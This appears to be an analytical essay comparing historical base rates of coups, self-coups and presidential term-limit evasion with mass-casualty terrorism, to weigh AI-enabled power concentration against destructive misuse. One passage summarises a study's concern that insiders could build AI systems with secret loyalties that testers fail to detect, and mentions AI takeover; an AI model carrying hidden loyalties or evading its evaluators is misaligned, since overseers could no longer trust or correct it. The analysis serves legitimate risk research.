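# Base rates of power-seeking rulers and mass-casualty terrorists in ranking AI risks

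## The argument from history and the rankings it is meant to support

Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its users ask. Writers on AI risk usually divide this danger into two kinds. In *destructive misuse*, individuals or groups use AI to cause mass death or damage, for example by following its instructions for making a biological weapon. In *power concentration*, a person or small group gains largely unchecked control of one or more states. AI systems that pursue goals of their own are a separate danger, usually called misalignment or AI takeover.

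The ranking matters because some remedies for one risk make the other worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes this as a tension between control and distribution. People who mainly fear bioterrorism have reason to keep the most capable models in the hands of governments and trusted parties, while those who mainly fear a seizure of power have reason to spread the models widely, so that no small group holds them alone.

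One argument for ranking the use of AI to seize power above its use in mass-casualty terrorism is historical. Military officers and presidents have often seized or extended power, while groups that set out to kill large numbers of people, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, are rare. The inference depends on which acts one counts and among which people.

### Terms

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in a given population over a given period, used as a starting estimate for a new case. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and coups at the research institute Forethought, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. That is a base rate of at least four a year.

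The *reference class* is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate, and the choice of class can determine the answer. Davidson added that the coups happened mostly outside mature democracies, so an estimate for Canada based on all states will be far higher than one based on states like Canada. An unprecedented event may have no obvious reference class. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* deals with this by building reference classes from events in other domains.

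An *actor-year* is one actor observed for one year. If there had been 150 states throughout those fifty years, that would be 7,500 state-years, and 200 coups would mean about one for every 37 state-years. "Four a year worldwide" and "under 3 per cent per state per year" describe the same events. The gap between the two kinds of figure grows with the number of actors. If one person in a hundred million attempted a massacre in a given year, the rate per actor-year would be tiny, but there would still be eighty attempts in a world of eight billion people.

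A *coup* is an illegal, overt attempt by people within the state, usually soldiers, to remove the sitting executive. In 1967, for example, sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin). In a *self-coup*, a sitting leader tries to take or keep power by unconstitutional means. The standard example is Alberto Fujimori's closure of the Peruvian Congress in 1992. In *democratic backsliding*, an elected government weakens elections, courts, the press or other checks, usually step by step. Davidson's example is Hungary in the 2010s, where Viktor Orbán's government put pressure on the media and altered the electoral system.

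It is hard to separate self-coups from democratic backsliding. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson treats "self-coup" and "executive coup" as the same thing and gives Venezuela as the best example of a complete one. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, yet the coup is hard to date. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 article by Rose Hadshar, calls the line between self-coups and backsliding "blurry and political". A count that includes only events with clear dates will therefore miss much of what happened in Venezuela.

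A *mass-casualty motive* is the wish to kill large numbers of people indiscriminately. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Death tolls are a poor guide to this motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the deadliest mass killings have mostly been incidental, such as the deaths of an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 from smallpox brought by Europeans. In 1763, by contrast, the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to spread smallpox through infected blankets, but historians cannot tell how many of the hundred or so Native Americans who died in Ohio Country that year died because of the plot. Amherst also fits the definition awkwardly, because he wanted to destroy a whole people rather than kill indiscriminately, and he was a state's military officer when he planned it.

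### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the historical argument runs like this:

1. Many people in power have tried to gain more of it, or to keep it for longer than the rules allowed.
2. Few people have tried to kill on a mass scale.
3. Motive persists when means change. Those who sought power or mass death with old tools will seek the same with new ones, and few others will start.
4. So, if both kinds of actor have equal capability, power concentration is the likelier catastrophe.

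The argument assumes that AI will let a novice build a pathogen and let a president do without an army of human soldiers. Its premises don't address the technical question of whether it will. The conclusion is also only about likelihood, so a reader could accept it and still fear destructive misuse more if they think an engineered plague would be worse than a dictatorship.

Premises 1 and 2 describe what people did, but the conclusion depends on what people want. The two can differ because hardly anyone attempts what looks impossible. The number of attempts is roughly the number of people who want an outcome multiplied by the share of them who think they can bring it about, so it can be low because either factor is low.

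For coups, the second factor has often been high. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains a military coup as a problem of expectations. No soldier wants to end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess whom the rest will back. The plotters take a radio station and some government buildings, announce that the generals are with them, and wait. If nobody contradicts the broadcast, soldiers start to believe the claim and act on it, which makes it true. A minority can succeed this way even when most of the army would have preferred the old government. 80,000 Hours cites a 1981 coup in Ghana that only ten soldiers carried out. Officers in weakly governed states therefore often had the means to stage a coup, so the record of coups in those states fairly directly reflects how many officers wanted to try.

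The record of mass killing by disease is much harder to read that way. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that bioterrorism has been extremely rare and attributes this mostly to limited technology. It also claims that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If that is right, premise 2 is true but is little evidence about motive. However, the post offers hardly any evidence for the second claim, and its author says the breakdown of risk by actor rests on "vibes and heuristics". Barak also attributes the rarity of attacks with CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) to practical obstacles. The attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it, all without being caught.

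Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises a more specific objection to premise 3 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so may be negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined character and a great deal to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers has none of these. An AI system that coaches the loner to the virologist's level breaks this correlation. On this account, premise 3 can hold for every individual, with nobody's motives changing, and still fail for the class of capable people because new people have joined it.

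He acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is some evidence against his view. He replies that when only skilled people can carry out an attack, the successful attackers will be skilled even if many others who wanted to try were not. He predicts that if attacks no longer required skill, less able people with the same wish would begin to act on it, as they already do in crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings.

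Amodei also gives the best reasons to think that such people would not use the new weapon. A pathogen may well infect the person who releases it, and it is hard to aim at particular people. It does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and the work might take months of patience, which most disturbed individuals lack. He also observes that murder follows fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters in the 1990s and 2000s, and he knows of no change in technology that would explain the switch. He calls all this "very flimsy protection", and the last observation partly supports him. If the preferred form of killing can change while the tools stay the same, past preferences are weak evidence about future ones, so biological attacks might become common or might never do so.

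The evidence about rulers deserves the same scrutiny but gets it less often. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, perhaps because leaders do not want them, or perhaps because leaders who do want them cannot find accomplices. Davidson's account of the United States leans towards the second explanation. It describes military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and expecting the same of their colleagues, so a president who asked for help with a self-coup would get very little. If machines replaced the soldiers, a self-coup would depend on whether the president wanted one. The rarity of coups is poor evidence about that because, as with pathogens, people who had the motive may have lacked the means.

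The first two premises also draw on different populations. Premise 1 is about people in power, who have already been selected for ambition, while Premise 2 is about everyone. We would expect a larger share of presidents to have grabbed power than of all people to have attempted massacres, even if the desire for power were no more common among the general public than the desire to kill many people. The leaders' record is the right reference class if the relevant capability goes to heads of state, generals and the executives of AI companies. It is very weak evidence of what a random subscriber would do with the same tools, and the ranking also depends on how many such people have access.

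### Who ranks the risks, and on what grounds

Amodei comes closest to an explicit ranking. After describing how AI could help individuals and small groups kill, he writes that we should be worried, "likely substantially more so," about its use to wield or seize power. His reasons have little to do with frequency. He explains in a footnote that seizing power depends on whether one actor can amass enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the actors to watch are the strongest ones and those closest to AI. But where attack is much easier than defence, weak actors can cause destruction too, and the defender has to guard against the most numerous threats.

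His fears about power follow from that reasoning. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. An autocracy run on AI would not have those limits. A country that alone possessed very powerful AI might also dominate all the others. His criteria for whom to watch do include a history of repression, along with access to AI and existing political power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, the industry he works in.

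He rejects a step the historical argument needs, that mass killing is a small risk because few people want to commit it. Even if the motive to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, he writes, "it only has to materialize once". He would bet against biological attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible, but over millions of people and a few years he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions. His view therefore gives the base-rate argument little support, even though he shares its conclusion that power concentration ranks higher.

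Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the main study of the other danger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) concludes that preventing such coups should be "a top priority for anyone committed to defending democracy and freedom". The case rests on three things that AI would change:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone, and so would no longer need to win human supporters.
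- Someone inside an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties that testers fail to find.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

The study acknowledges that coups have traditionally been rare in stable democracies and argues that AI could end that immunity. This is close to the reverse of a base-rate argument, because the study expects the low historical rate to stop holding. It does use past coups to show that a few battalions can be enough, but that is a point about means, not frequency. It does not compare coups with terrorism. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the study, does rank the risk of coups, but against AI takeover, calling coups comparable in importance and much more neglected.

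80,000 Hours places extreme power concentration "among the most pressing problems in the world", below its top-rated problem, AI systems that seize power for themselves. Hadshar's reasons again concern new developments. Automation could take away the economic power that makes governments attend to most people, and the first developer to automate AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals. She writes that democracies do sometimes backslide all the way to dictatorship, "but it's rare". The rating also reflects how few people work on the problem (a few dozen, by her count) and how tractable it might be, so a high rating does not imply that the event is more probable than a bioterrorist attack. She discusses bioweapons as part of a trade-off, since the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. She leaves open whether power concentration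 would, on balance, make other AI risks better or worse.

Davidson states half of the historical argument. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says that military coups are historically "common when people can get away with it" and that democracy has been more the exception than the rule. This is premise 1, with a hint of premise 3, but he does not compare it with a count of would-be mass killers. Barak states both halves. On Windows on Theory he describes CBRN attacks as "very rare", says that a democracy always risks sliding into authoritarianism, with or without AI, and says he is particularly concerned about concentrated power. A reader can easily combine these into premises 1, 2 and 4, but Barak does not. He guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of many causes rather than any single one.

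*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* does appeal to motive when it suggests that preventing AI-enabled coups could be particularly important because fanatical and malevolent actors have a "propensity for power grabs". But this describes only what such people tend to do, and doesn't compare how many of them would rather rule with how many would rather kill.

The argument is more often implied than stated, and none of these writers derives a ranking from the two frequencies. The positions of Amodei, Forethought and 80,000 Hours rest on forecasts about technology, so refuting the argument would leave them mostly intact. Showing that it is sound would give these positions support that the writers have not relied on so far.

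### Two ladders of motive

"Seeking more power" and "seeking mass death" each cover a wide range of ambitions. It helps to rank the aims within each category by how extreme they are, then pair those at the same level.

| Height | Rulers | Killers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Overstaying a term in office | Killing dozens of people |
| Middle | A self-coup, then dictatorship | Killing as many people as possible |
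| High | Dominating other states | Killing everyone |

The rows are not matched by harm. A president who bends the constitution to serve a third term has done something far less terrible than a gunman who murders thirty people, and the table gives no way to convert one harm into the other. It does prevent a comparison in which a common aim represents the full range of one kind and a very rare aim represents the full range of the other.

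The same historical facts can support either ranking, depending on which groups are compared. Leaders who overstayed their terms far outnumber people who tried to exterminate humanity, so power-seeking looks like the greater danger. But the ranking reverses if the comparison is between mass shooters and rulers who tried to bring the whole world under their control, because the shooters are far more numerous. The familiar version of the argument is closer to the first comparison than it may appear. It compares coups, self-coups and every degree of backsliding, most of them low or middling in ambition and confined to one country, with groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which were among the more ambitious killers.

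Examples also shift between rungs. Amodei's list of able killers includes Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over seventeen years and the letters killed five, mostly through attacks on chosen targets. These cases show that skilled people sometimes turn to murder, which is Amodei's point, but they barely reach the bottom rung as evidence of a mass-casualty motive.

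A fair comparison counts only aims large enough to amount to the catastrophe in question. For power concentration, that means dictatorship at the least, and for the worst scenarios it means control over other states. 80,000 Hours stresses that a small group that seized one institution, even the most powerful government in the world, might still be far from making all the important decisions about the future. The number of coups therefore overstates the number of people who would have taken over the world if they could.

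Low rungs are still relevant because better means can move people to higher rungs even if their aims stay the same. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible might kill dozens with a rifle, but could kill millions with a contagious pathogen. Something similar could happen with a ruler. Forethought argues that very rapid progress might give the leading AI country, currently the United States, such extreme dominance over the rest that whoever staged a successful coup there could end up in effective control of the world. A president who only wanted to stay in office might then be able to reach the higher rungs easily. Whether that president would do so depends on the person, and can't be inferred from the number of presidents who overstay their terms.

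The rate of a less extreme act has to be multiplied by the share of people committing it who go further when they can. Suppose, for illustration, that three leaders in ten try to outstay their terms and one in ten of those goes on to make himself dictator. The rate that bears on power concentration is then 3 per cent, not 30. The same discount applies to killers, so mass shooters count towards the risk of an engineered epidemic only in proportion to the share who would have chosen a pathogen over a gun.

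## Counts of coups and self-coups since the Second World War

The historical argument starts from the premise that people in power often try to get more of it. Coups supply most of the numbers behind that premise, because a successful coup is hard to miss: it changes who governs a country. Political scientists have been listing coups since the 1960s, but their totals range from 491 attempts to 1,161 events, mostly because they count different things.

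### What the compilers count

Most scholars use the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), which requires that the plotters come from within the state and target the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. The Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 is not counted as a coup, because foreigners carried it out. The Iranian coup of 1953 is included because Iranians carried it out, although it probably would not have happened without the CIA.

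Powell and Thyne built their list by merging 14 earlier datasets and searching newspaper archives for events they could not match across sources. They rejected about 810 of 1,259 doubtful cases. These included 171 that they could find no evidence for, 167 that were mostly plots or rumours with no open move, 153 rebel offensives and 52 self-coups. Their final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. Zhu's *Autocoups Redefined* (2024) uses a later version of the list with 491 attempts, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successes by 2024, so the success rate has stayed at almost exactly half.

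The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, run at the University of Illinois, has a much longer list of 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. It includes 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies thwarted before the plotters acted. Of the 880 attempted coups, 54 per cent succeeded.

Part of the difference comes from the Cline Center's broader definition, set out in *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022). The definition requires identifiable initiators, an organised plan, illegal or irregular means, and a credible threat to someone who has real control over national policy, but the initiators can be rebels or private citizens, and the target can be a legislature or a court. It therefore includes self-coups, which the Cline Center calls auto-coups, and "dissident coups" by small groups of discontented people outside the government.

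The Cline total also grows when researchers re-examine the past. An earlier release of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* listed exactly 1,000 events up to the end of 2023, so the list gained 161 in about two years. According to the Cline Center's version log, researchers took 66 of these from cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from another dataset, Colpus, and found the other 48 in routine annual reviews. At least 70 per cent of the growth therefore reflects more thorough research and is not evidence that coups became more common. Recorded conspiracies grew by 37 per cent and successful coups by only 7 per cent, as one would expect if plots are easier to miss than successful coups.

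Chin, Carter and Wright created Colpus, a dataset of coups since the Second World War, because no existing global dataset recorded who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime (*Varieties of Coups D'état*, 2021). Chin and Wright wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that about half of ordinary coup attempts succeed. They had also recorded 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, of which more than 80% succeeded.

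Chin and Wright count a self-coup only if the leader does something concrete, observable and illegal. They therefore leave out Evo Morales of Bolivia, who escaped his term limit in 2017 with the approval of the courts. Zhu argues that a sincere reform of term limits would apply only to the leader's successors, and so counts any extension that benefits the incumbent as an "autocoup", however legal it looks. Zhu finds 110 autocoup attempts in 73 countries between 1945 and 2023, of which 79 per cent succeeded. But Zhu excludes leaders who crush the legislature without trying to stay beyond their terms, whom Chin and Wright include.

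### South Korea, December 2024

A recent case shows how much these rules matter. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television, the country's first in 45 years. According to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*, he said "anti-state forces" behind the opposition were paralysing the country. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his appointments and threatening his budget.

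GIGA (2025), a German research institute, traces Yoon's martial law plan back to at least March 2024. Yoon had put former pupils of his high school in important posts in the army, police and intelligence service, and the commanders of the units involved met secretly during the year. On the night, special forces were supposed to seal off the National Assembly while military intelligence officers arrested leading opposition politicians and election officials. Troops seized the offices of the National Election Commission but were slow to reach the Assembly. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself rushing to the building and asked citizens to defend it. Crowds held the soldiers back from the main hall, and the 190 legislators who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in six hours after his announcement.

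The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the impeachment, removing him from office. It found that the decree violated constitutional procedure and disregarded the conditions in the Martial Law Act that protect the Assembly's right to request an end to martial law. GIGA thinks that a "less amateurish attempt" might have succeeded, partly because key commanders were personally loyal to Yoon. Some soldiers stalled or refused orders, but many obeyed.

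Powell and Thyne's list of coups, the most widely used, would leave out Yoon's action even though soldiers surrounded a parliament on illegal orders. The list includes only attempts to unseat the chief executive, and Yoon was the chief executive. For the same reason, Powell and Thyne excluded Khaled el-Azm's attempt to seize unconstitutional powers after he became Syria's premier in 1962. Under the Cline Center's definitions, Yoon's action was an attempted auto-coup, because a sitting president used illegal means to make the legislature powerless and went well beyond planning. Chin and Wright include it among their 46 cases.

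Zhu's data stop in 2023, but the definition would probably exclude Yoon anyway. The pressures GIGA describes were deadlock with the Assembly, investigations of his wife and theories about election fraud, none of which amounts to an attempt to outstay his term. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015), which documents another long-running list, also excludes auto-coups from its coup count.

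| Dataset | Period | Events | Success rate | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2024 | 491 coup attempts | 50% | Not a coup |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 coups and attempts, plus 281 conspiracies | 54%, without conspiracies | Attempted auto-coup |
| Colpus, self-coups only (Asia Times) | 1945–2024 | 46 attempts by elected leaders | Over 80% | Failed self-coup |
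| Zhu | 1945–2023 | 110 attempts to extend a term | 79% | Probably excluded |

### How often coups happen

Dividing 491 attempts by about 75 years gives six or seven a year worldwide, but the rate has fallen so far that recent decades are all below this average. Earlier versions of Powell and Thyne's list show how the total breaks down by period. The list had 457 attempts by the end of 2010 and 474 by September 2015, according to *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, a guide to a copy of the data. Powell and Thyne also wrote that the decade ending in 2010 had "almost three dozen" attempts, which the table below treats as 35.

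The table's rates per state are based on an assumed average of 135 states between 1950 and 2000 and 190 after that. This gives about 11,400 state-years in total, close to the 11,365 country-years that Zhu reports for the period since 1950.

| Period | Attempts | Years | Attempts per year | State-years | Attempts per 100 state-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2000 | 422 | 51 | 8.3 | 6,900 | 6.1 |
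| 2001–2010 | 35 | 10 | 3.5 | 1,900 | 1.8 |
| 2011–September 2015 | 17 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 900 | 1.9 |
| October 2015–2024 | 17 | about 9 | 1.9 | 1,700 | 1.0 |
| Whole period | 491 | about 75 | 6.6 | 11,400 | 4.3 |

These figures are approximate, especially in the later rows, because the compilers sometimes revise old entries, so differences between versions of the data can include corrections as well as new coups. The overall fall is too large for these corrections to explain. A state's chance of a coup attempt each year fell from about 6 per cent in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1 per cent in the past decade.

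The first row also does not show the peak, which Powell and Thyne place in the mid-1960s, with smaller rises in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 and another twelve in 1966. The world had roughly 120 states at the time, so each of those years had about one successful coup for every ten states. In the mid-to-late 1970s, between three and nine coups succeeded each year.

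Successful coups have become more frequent since 2020, after an unusually low level in the preceding years. Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and 2021, in Myanmar, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon in 2023. This count of nine excludes Chad, where officers installed the dead president's son in 2021. The previous four years had only two clear cases, in Zimbabwe and Sudan. The 2020–2023 rate of 2.3 a year is still below the average of 3.7 between 1950 and 2010.

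Coups and coup attempts have continued. In October 2025 an army unit took power in Madagascar after weeks of protests, and on 26 November soldiers seized power in Guinea-Bissau. Loyal troops defeated a coup attempt in Benin that December. Powell and Thyne's data page provisionally lists an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, whose outcome they had not yet coded. They also announced "substantial revisions" to the whole list, so the totals above may soon change.

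Africa Defense Forum, a magazine about African security, cites research by Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell on why plotters have become bolder. A coup in a neighboring country, local support and indifference abroad can all encourage them. The African Union suspends countries after coups and demands that coup leaders stay out of the elections that follow, but they increasingly ignore the demand. If this explanation is right, officers' expectations about the consequences of a coup may have changed since 2019, while the number who want power may have stayed about the same.

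Self-coups, by contrast, have become more frequent. Chin and Wright count 46 over 80 years, or about 0.6 a year, but a third of them happened in the most recent decade, a rate of about 1.5 a year compared with 0.4 before. Zhu counts 5,303 country-years of democracy since 1950, so the long-run rate is about 0.9 attempts per 100 democratic country-years.

In the past decade, elected leaders attempted nearly as many self-coups (about 1.5 a year) as there were coup attempts worldwide (1.9 a year). Since self-coups succeed more often, the numbers of *successful* coups and self-coups were probably about equal. Chin and Wright add that coups were the leading cause of democratic breakdown during the Cold War and that self-coups have been the leading cause since. A version of the historical argument that relies on the many coups of the 1960s is therefore based on a kind of power grab that has become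 much rarer, while self-coups have become more common.

### Which countries have them

Coups are very unevenly distributed. Between 1950 and 2010, Powell and Thyne found 169 attempts in Africa, 145 in the Americas, 72 in the Middle East, 59 in Asia and 12 in Europe. Ninety-four states had at least one, so about half the states in the world had none. By 2015, Bolivia had had 23, Argentina 20 and Sudan 14, which together account for one attempt in eight.

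The conditions that best predict a coup are partly caused by earlier coups. Zhu cites a review by Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, who tested 66 possible causes and found that slow economic growth, previous coup attempts and other political violence were the strongest predictors. In 1990 the political scientists John Londregan and Keith Poole described a "coup trap", in which poverty makes a coup more likely and one coup makes another more likely. A country that has long avoided both poverty and coups therefore has a much lower risk than the world average.

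80,000 Hours states that "there are almost never coups in mature democracies", and the European record fits this well. Only four of the twelve attempts in Europe succeeded, and the famous cases come from countries that were not mature democracies. Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship in 1974, and the officers who held the Spanish parliament hostage in 1981 were attacking a democracy less than four years old. Chile fits less well, because it had had elected civilian governments for about four decades when General Augusto Pinochet took power in 1973, though it was much poorer than Western Europe. The statement is true if "mature" means both old and rich, but less clearly true if it means only old.

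Twenty rich, old democracies, such as Sweden, Canada and the United States, observed over 75 years give 1,500 state-years without a successful coup. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, its true chance per trial is probably (with 95 per cent confidence) below 3 divided by *n*, which here is 0.2 per cent a year. The worldwide rate of successful coups since 1950 is 245 in 11,400 state-years, or 2.1 per cent, so these countries are probably at least ten times safer than average. Successful coups there are very rare, but the record is too short to show that the risk is negligible, since a risk of 0.2 per cent a year would still amount to about 4 per cent over twenty years.

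The statement is weaker for self-coups. Chin and Wright write that they typically don't happen in long-established democracies such as the United States, but they count one there: Donald Trump's pressure on state officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the 2020 election. Zhu also counts it, as a refusal to accept an unfavourable result. The Cline Center classifies the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted auto-coup and an attempted dissident coup, because it involved both the president and organised groups with their own plans. The center first classified it only as a dissident coup, and KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported that the only other American entry then was a Communist Party conspiracy in 1948.

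The political scientist Aurel Croissant told OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster, that in both Washington and Seoul the president or his supporters tried to stop another branch of government from doing its constitutional duty and holding the executive to account. South Korea was also rich and had been a democracy for 37 years, so two such countries had self-coup attempts within four years of each other. Both attempts failed, while most self-coup attempts elsewhere succeed, which is some evidence that mature democracies resist them better.

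Zhu's statistical analysis of 1,028 leaders' periods in office found no detectable effect of income per head on whether a leader attempted an autocoup. Democratic leaders also did not differ detectably from leaders of military or dominant-party regimes. Attempts were clearly more common only in personalist regimes, where power rests with one individual. The definition of an autocoup may explain part of this pattern, because a dictator without a term limit has no term to extend. Still, the analysis does not support the idea that wealth protects countries from autocoups as it seems to protect them from military coups.

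The United States leads in AI now, and Forethought suggests that China might later. Soldiers have not removed the leader of either country since 1950, and the world average of 4.3 coup attempts per 100 state-years would greatly overstate the risk in the United States. But both countries appear in Zhu's data on autocoups, China as one of twelve post-communist cases, only two of which failed. For these two countries, the historical record is mainly a reason to worry about the leader already in power.

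### What attempts reveal about motive

Half of all coup attempts fail, but the failures are as useful as the successes as evidence of motive. Yoon's attempt lasted six hours, but it is as good a sign of what he was willing to do as a successful one would have been. The risks make the evidence stronger, because people seldom take such risks for something they hardly want. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to agree to new elections in which he would not stand.

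An attempt is also a sign that someone expected to win. Chin and Wright point out that a president who tries a self-coup presumably thinks the chances are good. The success rates of 50 and 80 per cent are consistent with this. If everyone who wanted more power tried to take it, we would expect many hopeless attempts and much lower success rates. People seem to wait for a good opportunity, so the count of attempts probably understates how many want more power.

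In 2017, while South Korea's Constitutional Court was considering President Park Geun-hye's impeachment, the defence minister ordered a plan for using martial law against protesters if the court reinstated her. The court removed her, and nobody carried out the plan. GIGA describes it only because the order later became public. If Yoon had changed his mind in November 2024, eight months of preparation might have left no trace in any dataset.

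Counting conspiracies corrects for only some of this. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies include only those that were discovered, and some may not have been real. Governments have an incentive to invent plots to justify repression, which is one reason Powell and Thyne exclude plots. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot, and it is unclear whether they would ever have acted. The Center for Systemic Peace gives a similar warning and records alleged plots separately from coup attempts. So the list of conspiracies includes some people who did not intend a coup and misses others who did, and nobody knows which error is larger.

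There is also a bias in the other direction, because some coup-makers want to remove a ruler without ruling themselves. The officers who overthrew the government of Mauritania in 2005 arranged elections and banned members of the military from standing. Powell and Thyne chose their seven-day rule partly because of such cases. They considered judging success by whether the plotters got the government they wanted, but concluded that motives are almost impossible to establish, since nearly all coup leaders say they are acting for democracy and freedom.

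Other researchers have tried to infer motive from what the plotters changed. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) separates coups that aimed to change the regime from those that only replaced the leader. Chin and colleagues designed Colpus to record similar information. Replacing the leader may still be a bid for personal power, and a general who promises elections may cancel them. Still, it would be a mistake to count all 491 attempts as bids for dictatorship.

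A final difficulty is that coup rates are counted per state, although every state has many people who could lead a coup. If each state has a hundred such officers and ministers, 4.3 coup attempts per 100 state-years is only about 4 attempts per 10,000 actor-years. Only one person in each country can lead a self-coup at any given time, so Chin and Wright's 0.9 attempts per 100 democratic country-years is already a rate per actor-year. On these assumptions, an elected head of government is about twenty times as likely to attempt a self-coup in a given year as a senior officer or minister is to lead a coup attempt, even though coups have been far more numerous.

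## How many leaders try to extend their own power

A leader who wants more power seldom needs a self-coup. A president can amend the constitution, replace the judges or postpone the election without deploying soldiers. Estimating how many leaders do this requires a list of everyone who had the chance, including those who left office on time. A list of presidents who reached their term limits comes close, because each had to either leave by a set date or find a way around the rule.

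### Presidents at the end of their last term

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at almost every country that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000. They noted the year in which each incumbent's last permitted term ran out and found 234 such expiries in 106 countries up to August 2018. They then searched news reports and scholarship to see what each president had done as the date approached. In 60 cases they found a serious attempt to get round the limit, a rate of 26 per cent. (Their text calls this about a third, which is too high.)

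Six of the 60 attempts would have benefited a past or future president. In Costa Rica, for example, former president Óscar Arias asked the supreme court to strike down the limit so that he could run again. The other 54 attempts, equal to 23 per cent of expiries, were to keep the incumbent in office. The same president can be counted more than once, because one who wins an extra term then reaches a second limit. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia is counted twice. He secured an amendment that let him stay on in 2006, then failed to get another in 2010.

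| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Persuade the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the old president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

Amending the constitution is popular because it gives the president the firmest legal footing, but it is also very visible and gives opponents a bill to rally against. When amendments failed, mass protest was usually the reason. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament building. Courts did much less to stop presidents. Colombia's constitutional court was the only national court to halt an attempt, when it blocked Uribe's second, and courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful cases. The successor method usually fails because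 it depends on the successor staying obedient after taking office. Vladimir Putin's arrangement with Dmitry Medvedev is the famous exception.

None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright, though Versteeg and colleagues cite nine earlier leaders who did, between 1870 and 1993. Most of the 60 attempts therefore don't qualify if "beyond their legal limits" means breaking the law. It is more useful here to count any attempt to stay beyond the limit that applied when the term began, because a president who rewrites the rule in his own favour has shown that he wants more power than it allowed him, whether or not a legislature agreed.

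The researchers also had to decide how much a president must do before it counted as an attempt. They included Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who withdrew his amendment the day before it was due in parliament because he realised it might fail. They left out Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who admitted that he had wanted to stay on but had done nothing because he knew it would never work. Such cases are rarely documented, but there must be others who never admitted it, so 26 per cent is probably too low an estimate of how many presidents wanted to stay.

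Some uncertainty also runs in the other direction, because a president's wishes can be hard to see. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again in 2017. He did not say whether he wanted to run until after the constitutional amendment allowing it had passed. The campaign seems unlikely to have gone ahead without his approval, but the evidence for his motive is indirect.

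The attempts were also concentrated outside the strongest democracies. Versteeg and colleagues write that about half of leaders tried to overstay when those countries are excluded. If they rounded this figure up as generously as the "third", the true share may be nearer 40 per cent. Either way, presidents of the strongest democracies must account for a large part of the 234 expiries and very few of the attempts. They may have had less desire to stay, or they may have known, like Rawlings, that trying would not work.

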